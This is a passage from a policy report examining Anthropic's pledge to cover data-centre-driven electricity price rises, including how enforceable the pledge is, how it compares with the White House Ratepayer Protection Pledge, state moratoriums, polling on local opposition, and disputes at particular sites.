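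Utilities may increasingly insist on lower use at peak hours anyway. CTVC's *The data center report we promise you haven't read* notes that contracts for large users often require them to cut demand when asked.

The strongest reason to refuse to lower use at peak hours is lost revenue. If a gigawatt of computing earns $100 billion a year, or about $11.4 million an hour, losing 22 hours of work would cost about $250 million. That estimate is high, because Anthropic's entire revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion and pausing a training run only delays it.

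A 1,000 MW site in PJM that could stay out of the capacity auction would save about $119 million a year at the $325 price. The pledge adds to this saving because Anthropic would also avoid repaying other customers for the capacity costs the site raises, which were $235 million a year in the earlier example. If Anthropic had to repay all of that, curtailment would save it $354 million, well above the $250 million in lost work. If it owed only the local utility's customers their $12 million, curtailment would save $131 million, which is less than the lost work, so Anthropic would do better to keep the chips running and pay.

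So Anthropic would have a reason to prevent the price rise under a broad reading of the pledge, but might not under a narrow one. If an hour of computing brought in half as much revenue, curtailment would barely pay for itself even under the narrow reading.

AI companies may also be more willing to tolerate interruptions than these sums imply. Holbrook and colleagues have seen off-grid projects planned for 99% or 99.9% availability. At 99%, a data centre would be without power for about 88 hours a year, four times the 22 hours of lost use in Duke's 76-gigawatt case. A company that accepts 88 hours to open sooner could presumably accept 22 for a faster grid connection, if the utility offered one.

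## What holds Anthropic to the pledge

At present, little except Anthropic's reputation holds it to the pledge. Anthropic has not published a formula for what it owes, named an auditor or accepted a penalty for paying nothing. The Next Web pointed out in August that no third party would verify the calculation and no regulator would approve it.

Promises about electricity costs come in four grades, listed here from weakest to strongest:

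| Kind of commitment | Example | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Anthropic's pledge | Almost nobody |
| Signed voluntary pledge | The White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Probably no court, though officials can put pressure on a company that signed |
| Contract with a utility or county | TeraWulf's power contract in Hawesville | The parties to the contract |
| Tariff or law | AEP Ohio's data centre tariff | The utility and its regulator |

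Anthropic's promises for a single site can have different levels of backing. At Hawesville, a contract backs its promise on grid upgrades, but only a public statement backs its promise on market prices.

Anthropic's pledge could be worth far more than a fixed payment, but nobody outside the company can tell how much it owes. *"Good-Neighbor" Commitments for Data Centers*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that Meta said it would give $1 million a year for 20 years to a county fund that helps families with energy bills in Indiana, where it is building a $10 billion data centre. Anyone can find out whether Meta has paid, but the amount may be unrelated to what the data centre adds to bills.

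### If Anthropic paid nothing

Suppose a Theseus site opens, an independent analyst estimates that it has cost the local utility's customers $12 million in a year, and Anthropic doesn't pay.

A resident would find it hard to enforce the pledge in court. US courts usually treat a general announcement as a statement of intent, not an offer that anyone can accept, and the resident has given Anthropic nothing in return. Courts do sometimes enforce a promise without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. A household that kept buying electricity as before would struggle to show that. A county that approved the site because of the pledge would have a better argument.

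A state attorney general could sue under consumer protection law if Anthropic misled the public. These laws can apply to what a company says about its conduct as well as its products. In 2002 California's Supreme Court allowed a false advertising case against Nike over its public defence of its factory conditions. But the attorney general would probably have to show that Anthropic never meant to pay or that it misdescribed what it paid. An honest disagreement about the amount would not be deception, and the pledge's terms are vague enough to make such a disagreement easy.

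The utility could collect only what its tariff or contract requires. If Theseus paid its electricity bill in full, the utility couldn't disconnect the site over Anthropic's failure to keep a pledge made in a press release. Utilities also have little financial reason to seek payment from Anthropic, since they generally pass the cost of electricity bought on the market on to their customers. A utility has much more leverage before it connects the site, when it can ask for the pledge to be included in the service contract.

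The state commission has similar leverage if the site needs a special contract, because it can make the pledge a condition of approval. It could also assign the site a larger share of grid costs in a later rate case. But it generally couldn't order Anthropic to compensate customers for higher market prices, because commissions regulate utilities and Anthropic may not be the utility's customer. The commission also has no authority in other states, where customers in the same regional market would be affected by the higher prices too.

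Anthropic's investors have stronger legal rights, but these protect shareholders, not ratepayers. Anthropic's stock market filing mentions the pledge, and investors can sue over false statements in the filing if they matter to the value of the shares. The pledge may be too small to matter to that value. In the earlier PJM example, the pledge, read broadly, cost $235 million a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $235 million is about 0.35% of its annual revenue.

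Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which means it must balance shareholders' financial interests with its stated mission and "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct", according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). People whose bills rise because of a data centre could plausibly count. But under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over that balance. After the listing, a company belonging to the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so other shareholders couldn't force a payment by voting for it.

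Concern for its reputation may hold Anthropic to the pledge more than any of these legal routes. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more, so it will keep asking communities to accept new sites. A county could check what happened to electricity bills near earlier sites. But breaking the pledge would hurt Anthropic's reputation only if people could tell it had done so. Without a published estimate, a year with no payment could mean that the site didn't raise prices or that Anthropic didn't pay for the increase.

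### Microsoft, OpenAI and the White House pledge

The Decoder noted that Microsoft and OpenAI made similar promises in January 2026, a month before Anthropic. Microsoft said it would "pay its own way" and planned to ask utilities and commissions to set its rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres, including new infrastructure. OpenAI promised to pay its own way on energy at its Stargate data centres, with a separate plan for each community.

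Microsoft's approach has the advantage of leading to a tariff or contract, which a regulator can enforce. But a rate that covers the cost of serving a data centre doesn't repay other customers for higher market prices. Anthropic was more explicit about these increases, which it offered to estimate and cover.

Microsoft and OpenAI then signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which President Trump had announced in February. Amazon, Google, Meta, Oracle and xAI signed it with them at the White House on 4 March, according to the EPA (2026), the US environmental regulator. Anthropic did not sign. The table compares Anthropic's February commitments with the terms in the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026).

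| Subject | Anthropic | White House pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Grid upgrades | Pay 100% of those needed to connect its data centres | Pay for all new delivery upgrades its data centres require, including "adequate" network upgrade costs |
| New power plants | Work to bring new supply online | Build, bring or buy new supply and pay its full cost |
| Higher market prices | Work with experts to estimate and cover them where new supply isn't online | A general promise to protect consumers from price hikes |
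| Power it doesn't use | No promise | Pay for power and equipment brought online for it, used or not |
| Times of scarcity | Invest in cutting its own use | Offer backup generators to the grid where possible |
| Local jobs | Forecasts for current projects | Hire locally and set up training |

The White House pledge is firmer than Anthropic's on new power plants and on equipment that a data centre stops using, which are the areas where Anthropic's terms are weakest. Anthropic's terms are better for customers whose bills have already risen, because Anthropic offers to cover the increase. Companies that signed the White House pledge promised to prevent price rises but did not say what they would do if they failed.

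Trump's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (White House, 2026) uses stronger language than the pledge, stating that the companies "guarantee that data centers' energy needs will not increase household electricity costs". But neither text includes a penalty, an auditor or a way to calculate the increase. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*, described the approach as a commitment by the industry itself in place of new legal mandates.

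#### The July signatories

On 23 July the White House announced more than 200 additional signatories (White House, *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers*, 2026). The Associated Press reported that they included 23 governors and at least 187 companies (ABC News, *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*, 2026).

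The list of signatories in the White House's *Data centers pay their way. Ratepayers pay theirs* had grown to more than 300 organisations by 23 November, but Anthropic still had not signed. Neither had Theseus, Macquarie, GIC, TeraWulf or Riot. Amazon, Google and xAI had signed, so the White House pledge covers some of the rented computing that Anthropic's own terms exclude, such as Colossus 1, which xAI originally used.

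The White House added utilities and governors partly to answer sceptics, including The Wall Street Journal, who doubted that technology companies could control prices set by others. SAFE, an energy security group, welcomed the expansion, saying that protection works only if the people who shape electricity rates are committed to it. Those people do need to take part, but their signatures don't make the promise enforceable. The governors agreed to carry out the principles only "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions", and just four of them govern any of PJM's 13 states.

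The campaign group Evergreen Action, in *Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge is No Substitute for Real Accountability* (2026), said the pledge had "no teeth". Another critic, in an Associated Press report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), accused companies that signed the pledge of opposing state efforts to make them keep it. Four of the signatories had opposed AEP Ohio's tariff settlement, which gives the accusation some support, although they did so before the pledge existed.

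The White House's best evidence that the pledge works is a list of agreements between companies and utilities, none of which involves Anthropic. The White House credits Entergy's agreement with Amazon in Mississippi with about $2 billion in benefits for customers, and says Meta is paying the full cost of connecting its data centre in Richland Parish, Louisiana. If those benefits arrive, it will be because utilities have enforceable contracts. The Louisiana example covers only the connection, and Earthjustice, which represents residents there, says they are still campaigning for more transparency.

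Signing the White House pledge would therefore add little legal force to Anthropic's promise. It would also commit Anthropic to paying for power and equipment that a site no longer uses, but Anthropic could make that commitment at Theseus sites without signing.

### Attempts to make such promises binding

The main bill in Congress, the Ratepayer Protection Act, would have made states consider a federal standard under which data centres pay the full cost of the new power plants and grid upgrades they need. States could have rejected the standard. In July a House committee narrowed the bill to data centres and approved it unanimously, E&E News reported in *House committee narrows data center energy bill*. Google and Microsoft supported it, according to *House Panel Narrows Bill To Protect Ratepayers From Data Center Hikes* (Davidson and Portuondo, 2026).

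The House passed the bill on 16 September by 417 votes to 3, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). An attempt to pass it quickly in the Senate failed the next day. The bill needed 60 votes there on 30 September but failed again, by 57 to 43, with only four Democrats in favour, Boudreaux (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate tanks bill meant to shield Americans*. Democrats said it didn't go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. The bill will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

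Supporters and critics of the House bill disagreed more about whether a standard that states can ignore is worth having than about who should pay. Martin Heinrich, the senior Democrat on the Senate energy committee, has proposed requiring large users to finance the grid equipment they need. Senator Chris Van Hollen has a bill to make AI companies cover the costs of expansion. Allison Clements, a former FERC commissioner, told Roll Call that the House bill was a useful sign of support for state and local action but would have limited direct effect. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought it would "largely reinforce" a change already under way in the states (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

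Even a state that adopted the standard would have enforced only part of Anthropic's pledge, because the standard dealt with the cost of new equipment, not with higher market prices.

#### Federal and state regulators

FERC can do more about market prices. Its June orders to six grid operators stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted but put the operators on a "short leash", according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026) reported that Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate its own solutions if the operators failed to act.

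In October, however, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to curtail large users that had no matching new generation, saying the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The ruling seriously complicates any attempt to make the pledge binding, because states regulate the data centre's retail service but not prices in a regional market, while FERC oversees the market but has limited authority over retail customers. FERC has yet to rule on the grid operators' November proposals.

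State action is further along. Davis Wright Tremaine described a dramatic increase in state legislation on data centres in 2026, but the most widespread binding rules are still large-load tariffs. Some states have put the principle into law, including Oregon, whose POWER Act of 2025 requires the state's commission to put very large data centres in their own rate class and assign that class the costs of serving it. Neither such laws nor large-load tariffs normally make a data centre repay customers for higher market prices, so that part of the pledge would still depend on Anthropic.

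### Anthropic's record since February

Fast Company's *Anthropic has vowed to pay for electricity price hikes* (2026) called the plan "short on details" in its headline. The Verge reported that Anthropic had given no details of any agreements with energy companies to carry it out.

Anthropic does not seem to have answered that criticism directly. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told NBC News in February that the costs of powering its models should fall on Anthropic, not on ordinary Americans. Anthropic called the commitments "the beginning of our efforts", promised updates and acknowledged that "company-level action isn't enough". It asked for federal policies to speed up permits, transmission lines and grid connections. Those policies could lower electricity prices, but they would not help ratepayers hold Anthropic to its pledge.

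Consumer advocates and energy-law scholars mostly want binding rules. The upfront payments that Maryland's consumer advocate requested from FERC would not depend on a company's goodwill. Martin and Peskoe's work on secret utility contracts suggests that even a binding promise should have its terms made public.

There is little sign so far that Anthropic has carried out the pledge. By 30 October, it had not updated the commitments on its website to name an outside expert or to report an estimate of its effect on prices, a utility agreement or a payment. No such agreement, estimate or payment appears to have become public elsewhere by early December. The Hawesville contract is TeraWulf's, not Anthropic's.

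The stock market filing has not changed this. No published account appears to quote a figure for the pledge's cost, or anything about Theseus, from the filing or its amendment.

It would be unfair to call this a broken promise, since Theseus has no known sites and the Hawesville and Rockdale campuses will not open until 2027. But Anthropic expected its first sites with Fluidstack to start opening in 2026, and customers can start paying before a site opens. Ten months was also long enough for Anthropic to choose an expert or publish a method, neither of which required a site.

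### What a checkable pledge would need

Anthropic could publish its method now. It would have to decide which customers count and how to treat joint effects and network savings. The simplest choices would be to compare against having no data centre and to charge the same amount per megawatt.

An independent analyst would then have to make the estimate. Anthropic could pay for the work and let the state commission choose the analyst. In PJM, the obvious candidate is Monitoring Analytics. The analyst should publish the estimate every year, even when it is zero. Otherwise, no one could tell whether Anthropic paid nothing because the site didn't raise prices or because it failed to cover an increase.

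The simplest way to pay is through a credit on customers' bills. In the earlier PJM example, a 1,000 MW site's share of the increase for one local utility was about $10 million a year. If that utility sold 10 billion kWh a year, the credit would be 0.1 cents per kWh, or $1 a month for the sample household. Repaying everyone in the market would be much harder, because PJM would probably need FERC's approval to credit every utility and supplier according to its share of peak demand.

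The payments should start in the first year for which a capacity auction counts the site's demand, even if the building isn't finished, and continue for as long as the site affects prices. For grid upgrades, Anthropic's obligation should last until the utility has recovered the cost, even if the lease ends first.

Someone other than Anthropic has to be able to enforce the promise. The most practical way is to write it into the site's contract with the utility, subject to the state commission's approval, and give the state's consumer advocate the right to demand payment. Anthropic should sign or guarantee that contract, because Theseus never made the pledge. A deposit worth two years of bill credits ($20 million in the local example) would let the utility keep crediting customers while the parties argued about the amount owed. The utility would need separate security for any grid upgrades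 it had not yet paid off.

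## Local opposition to data centres and what the pledge answers

Many people near a Theseus site would still object to it even if Anthropic paid everything it owed under the pledge, because electricity bills are only one of their complaints. Opponents across the country have become good at stopping or delaying data centres.

The most widely cited count comes from Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) found that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 US projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March. The figure for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). From April to June 2026, the tracker counted 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*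 (2026).

These totals combine projects that opponents blocked with projects they only delayed. An earlier report, Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, found $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed over two years. So opponents had blocked only 28% of the contested investment, and some of the rest may still go ahead. A few giant projects can also account for much of a quarter's total. A single $10 billion campus would make up 15% of the second-quarter figure.

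The 45 projects were more than half of the large developments that the tracker began following in that quarter. The share is probably lower for data centres in general, because a tracker is more likely to find a project with loud opponents.

Fortune (2026) reported that the number of opposition groups more than doubled, from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in the first quarter of 2026. The number grew only slightly in the second quarter, to 843, but by then every state except Hawaii had opposition groups.

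### Moratoriums

By August 2026 more than 100 local governments had banned or restricted data centres, and legislators in at least 15 states had proposed a statewide moratorium, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). The paper valued the blocked or delayed projects at $64 billion. Data Center Watch's earlier report gave the same total, so this is probably an old figure for all local opposition rather than a measure of these bans' effect.

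#### New York

New York has gone furthest. On 6 February, State Senator Liz Krueger and Assemblymember Anna Kelles introduced a moratorium bill, S.9144, that would have frozen state and local data centre approvals for three years (French, 2026, *New York Democrats propose sweeping pause on data center construction*). The campaign group Food & Water Watch supported the bill (*NY Legislators Introduce Strongest Data Center Moratorium Bill in the Country*, 2026).

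The legislature settled on one year instead. Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called the new bill a compromise that combined several others, according to WAMC's *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026). The bill passed the Senate 44 to 16 and the Assembly 102 to 39 on 4 June, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

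Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it. On 14 July she ordered her own one-year pause, which her office said would address residents' concerns sooner (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). Her order covers data centres over 50 MW that did not yet have construction permits, and exempts places such as hospitals and universities.

The legislature's bill is stricter. *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers* (Casper, 2026) reports that it would apply to data centres of 20 MW or more. The bill would also require developers to get at least a third of their energy from renewable sources, and would change how utilities classify data centres when setting charges. Hochul's office said in July that she might still sign it. She had not done so by 2 December, when supporters rallied to press her, according to *New York Lawmakers Say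 the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

If the Theseus partners chose a large site in New York today, they would wait until at least July 2027 for a permit, whatever Anthropic offered ratepayers. Hochul has also told state regulators to write rules making data centres supply their own power, and to consider a fund through which developers would pay for grid work. Those rules could require some of what Anthropic has promised voluntarily.

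#### Virginia and other states

Virginia has more than 680 data centres in operation or planned, according to *Data center moratorium bills stack up ahead of Virginia legislative session* (The Alexandria Brief, 2026). In October, State Senator Russet Perry, whose district includes part of Data Center Alley, filed a bill for a three-year halt to data centre approvals. *State senator calls for data center moratorium in Virginia* (Scott, 2026) reports that the bill would stop local governments from approving rezonings, special permits or site plans for data centres from 1 July 2027. The bill would also block state permits and related energy infrastructure, according to *Virginia Democratic Senator Proposes Statewide 3-Year Data Center Moratorium* (Krishnan, 2026).

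Perry wants the state to use the three years to plan for the effects on the grid, transmission lines and ratepayers (Potomac Local News, *Perry proposes statewide data center moratorium bill*, 2026). Hundreds of people rallied for a moratorium in Richmond on 24 October, citing energy costs and the environment (Nwoko, *Rally in Richmond to stop Virginia data centers*, 2026). Perry's bill is one of several similar bills that legislators won't take up until the session that begins in January 2027.

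Elsewhere the results have been mixed. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed an 18-month moratorium in April. Texas has stopped new grid connections for data centres until its grid operator completes an audit, which could delay a Theseus site there. The pause should matter less at Rockdale, where Riot already has an approved connection. Pennsylvania will issue state permits only to developers that pay for their own energy infrastructure, meet environmental standards and get the local government's consent. The pledge overlaps only with the requirement to pay for energy infrastructure.

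### What the polls found

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports a March 2026 survey that asked people whether they favoured or opposed building AI data centres in their local area. The sample was 1,000 adults, according to Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes*. Seventy-one percent opposed a local data centre, compared with 53% who opposed a local nuclear plant in Gallup's long-running question, on which the new wording was modelled. Opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001.

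*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) describes two surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The centre asked about "new data centers" without limiting the question to AI, and let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed them. The summer survey sampled 1,320 citizens and had a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points.

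| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 2–18 March | 71% | About 25% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, spring | February–March | 49% | 21% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer | 16 June–19 July | 61% | 14% |

The Gallup survey and Annenberg's spring survey took place at about the same time but differ by 22 points on opposition. Annenberg's neutral option probably explains much of the gap, since a quarter of its summer respondents chose it. Annenberg's own surveys are comparable with each other, and they show opposition rising 12 points in about four months, to 61% in the summer. The difference between that figure and Gallup's 71% in March is not evidence that opposition fell.

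A third poll, by Decision Desk, found that 69% of Americans opposed local AI data centres and 4% strongly supported them, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). In Annenberg's summer survey, majorities of Democrats (69%), Republicans (54%) and independents (53%) were opposed.

By early March, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the companies that signed the White House pledge had all promised to protect ratepayers, but opposition still rose in the months that followed. The promises clearly didn't end the opposition, but the rise is weak evidence that they were ineffective, because opposition might have risen faster without them and many respondents may never have heard of them.

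### What people object to

In April, Gallup asked people who opposed a local data centre to explain why in their own words. The table compares their answers and other common objections with the August pledge and the February commitments.

| Objection | Share of opponents, per Gallup | August pledge | February commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher electricity prices | Part of the roughly 20% who mentioned economic harm | Covers it | Cover it |
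| Energy use | 18% | No | Touch it, through new power plants and curtailment |
| Water use | 18% | No | Mention efficient cooling, with no limit on use |
| Air pollution and noise | Most of the 16% who mentioned pollution | No | General promise on environmental impacts |
| Land, traffic and quality of life | About 20% | No | No |
| Tax breaks and public money | Part of the same 20% as prices | No | No |
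| Few lasting jobs | No separate figure | No | Forecast jobs but don't guarantee them |
| Secrecy | No separate figure | No | No |
| AI itself | Most of the remaining answers | No | No |

Half of opponents mentioned the resources that data centres use. Some of those who said "energy" may have been thinking of their bills, so the share worried about electricity prices could be higher than the table suggests. It could also be lower, because the 20% who mentioned economic harm include people worried about the general cost of living or public spending.

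By a rough calculation, opposition in Gallup's March poll would fall from 71% to about 57% if the pledge won over every opponent who mentioned economic harm. It would fall to about 44% if the pledge also won over everyone who mentioned energy and the two groups didn't overlap. In practice the effect would be smaller, because people who stop worrying about their bills may still worry about the water supply.

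Gallup also found that 73% of Americans who worry about the availability and affordability of energy opposed a local data centre, compared with 65% of those who don't. The gap was much wider for the environment, with 78% of people who worry about its quality opposed, compared with 52% of those who don't. These results make it unlikely that most opponents would give way if someone covered their bills, though they don't prove that environmental worries cause the opposition.

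There is also evidence that bills matter more than people's unprompted answers suggest. A Pew Research survey found that 43% of Americans see data centres as a major reason for higher power bills, according to The Verge Today (2026). People may agree with that when a pollster suggests it, even if they don't think of it first.

#### Tax breaks, jobs and secrecy

Tax breaks could make a local deal look unfair even if nobody's electricity bill goes up. Hochul has said she will try to end New York's sales tax exemptions for data centres, and Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, has urged legislators to reconsider some financial incentives. Suppose a state gave a Theseus site a $30 million tax exemption, and Anthropic repaid the local utility's customers for a $10 million increase in their bills. Anthropic would have kept its pledge, but the public would still be $30 million worse off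 before counting the other taxes the site paid.

Jobs were the main reason people gave for favouring a local data centre, mentioned by 55% of supporters, while 13% mentioned tax revenue. Anthropic forecasts hundreds of permanent jobs across its current projects, a modest number given the billions of dollars it is spending, and most of the thousands of construction jobs will end when the buildings open.

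The effect of secrecy on local opposition is harder to measure, since people can't object to a contract they don't know about. The terms of the utility contracts that Martin and Peskoe studied were often confidential. Publishing the calculation behind the pledge would help a little, but residents would also want to know how much water a site uses and what tax breaks it gets.

#### Opposition to AI

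Objections to AI don't seem to explain the rise in opposition to data centres, though they are the reason some people object. In Annenberg's summer survey, 39% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, statistically unchanged since the spring. Opposition to local data centres was also about as common among people who had used AI many times in the past month (60%) as among those who hadn't used it at all (64%).

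### Whether paying for price increases changes minds

The best argument for the pledge is that higher electricity prices affect far more people than any other harm from a data centre. Noise and fumes affect the neighbours, but a price rise can affect everyone served by the same utility or market. A household 50 miles away may object only to its higher bill, and would have little reason to support a moratorium if Anthropic covered the increase.

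Those distant households also help to elect governors and legislators, who often cite electricity bills as a reason to act. When Hochul announced the pause, she said progress "shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill" and also cited water and noise (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). Perry's bill is partly about the effect on ratepayers. A pledge that demonstrably worked would weaken that part of the case for a statewide ban, though probably only if Anthropic repaid people across the whole market, not just near the site.

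The pledge would also answer a complaint that residents make about grid upgrades. Lorraine McAvoy, who lives near a contested project, asked who pays when developers need better infrastructure. Fortune quoted her answer as "the people, the consumers of the utility". Anthropic has promised to pay for all the upgrades needed to connect its sites.

However, residents may not believe the promise, or may see it as an attempt to buy their consent. Research on other unwanted facilities shows that the second reaction can be strong. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed people in a part of Switzerland where the government was considering a store for nuclear waste. About 51% said they would accept it. When the researchers offered yearly compensation, support fell to about 25%. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argued that many people had been willing to accept the store out of civic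 duty, and that the money removed that reason.

The Swiss result is a warning for the pledge, but the two cases differ. Few Americans seem to regard accepting a data centre as a civic duty, so there may be less goodwill for a payment to destroy. The Swiss offer would also have left residents richer in return for accepting a risk, whereas Anthropic is offering to make up for a loss, which most people wouldn't call a bribe.

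The pledge gives nobody a reason to want a data centre. If Anthropic repays a household the $4 a month that a site added to its bill, the household is no better off than it would have been without the site, and it still has to live with the traffic. President Trump has argued that communities which block data centres are choosing poverty over buildings that produce a great deal of money. That argument is about taxes and jobs, which the pledge doesn't provide. A community fund like the one Meta offered in Indiana would be closer to a benefit, though critics might call it a bribe.

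Distrust is probably the bigger obstacle. Residents would have to believe an estimate they can't check, from a company that decides how to calculate it. In Annenberg's survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, which suggests many people would prefer a rule to a company's promise. An independent estimate and a contract with the utility would help, but they wouldn't satisfy someone whose real objection is noise.

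A survey experiment could separate these reactions. Researchers would describe the same data centre to everyone, but tell some respondents that the company had promised to cover price increases, and others that a regulator would enforce the promise. If only the enforceable version reduced opposition, distrust would be the main problem. If neither version did, most people would be objecting to something other than electricity prices.

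Amodei said Anthropic made the commitments out of fairness to ordinary Americans. Fast Company and The Verge criticised the lack of detail, not the company's motives.

### Lacy Lakeview and Ross, Texas

A dispute near Waco, Texas, shows that a promise about electricity prices may matter little to the people closest to a site. In the summer of 2025, Infrakey, a new developer, bought 520 acres of farmland next to Ross, a town of 200 people. *Two mayors, one $10 billion AI data center, and a growing divide* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company plans a $10 billion AI campus that would use nearly a gigawatt. Anthropic also has leases near Waco, but it isn't clear whether they are connected to this site.

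Some residents of Ross own land that borders the site. But the site is farmland outside the town's limits, so Ross cannot tax or stop the project. Lacy Lakeview, a town of 7,500 people seven miles to the south, can legally annex the land and is moving to do so. It could then collect up to $50 million a year in taxes, or almost $6,700 per resident.

In December 2025 Lacy Lakeview approved an agreement with Infrakey. The town would pursue the annexation, help with permits, and possibly give Infrakey and related companies long-term rights to run power, water and cooling systems. In return, Infrakey offered a development that supporters of the project hope will transform the town's finances. The agreement isn't binding and doesn't commit the town to final approval. It made Infrakey the town's exclusive partner for 12 months, ending this month.

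Jim Jaska, the 80-year-old mayor of Ross, once coached Charles Wilson, the mayor of Lacy Lakeview, in football and baseball at the local junior high school. They now disagree about the campus, largely because one town would get the money while its neighbour would be exposed to noise, traffic and construction.

Suppose Infrakey made a pledge like Anthropic's, and the campus raised bills by $4 a month. Ross has perhaps 80 households, so the whole town would receive less than $4,000 a year. Households in Lacy Lakeview would get the same $4 a month, on top of their town's tax revenue. The payment would be fair for electricity, since both towns would face the same price rise, but it wouldn't change the unequal split of everything else or give Ross a vote.

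Ross would need other things from a developer: a share of the tax revenue, limits on noise and water use that the town could enforce, or a place in the negotiations. Pennsylvania's requirement for local consent partly meets the last need, but it might not help a town in Ross's position, because the consent would come from whichever government had authority over the land.

### Memphis, Hawesville and Monterey Park

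The best-known local fight at a site that Anthropic uses took place before Anthropic arrived. Elon Musk's xAI ran gas turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis without air permits, and nearby residents complained about the pollution. In June 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the civil rights group NAACP, gave notice that it would sue. Opponents wanted the county to refuse a permit, but in July the county health department approved 15 permanent turbines, which xAI said would have pollution controls.

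The pledge wouldn't have helped those residents even if Anthropic had already been the tenant. It doesn't cover Colossus 1, and the residents were objecting to air quality rather than their electricity bills.

The pledge is more relevant at Hawesville, where TeraWulf's power contract did not settle who would pay for regional power lines. Anthropic could answer objections about this by confirming that its pledge to cover price increases includes the campus's share of the cost of those lines.

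McGuireWoods reports that 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centres. That is far higher than the opposition in any of the national polls, perhaps because opponents were more likely to vote. A developer can't get around such a ban by offering to cover price increases, because the city can no longer grant a permit.

### The November 2026 elections

Data centres were a campaign issue in the November elections but don't seem to have decided many races. Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and utility bills that they blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI probably swung votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

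In New York's race for governor, voters chose between Hochul, who had imposed the country's first statewide pause on data centres, and her Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, who called a moratorium too broad and said it would make New York less competitive. Blakeman wanted each community to decide for itself and said developers must offer adequate incentives to the places that host data centres. NY Renews' *Gov Hochul* (2026) reports that Hochul won and urges her to sign the stricter bill.

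Her victory shows that a governor can halt large data centres and keep her job, but New York leans Democratic and the race involved many other issues. Blakeman's position may be more informative for Anthropic. He opposed a moratorium but still thought that host communities should get something in return, and a promise to leave their electricity bills unchanged might not have satisfied him.
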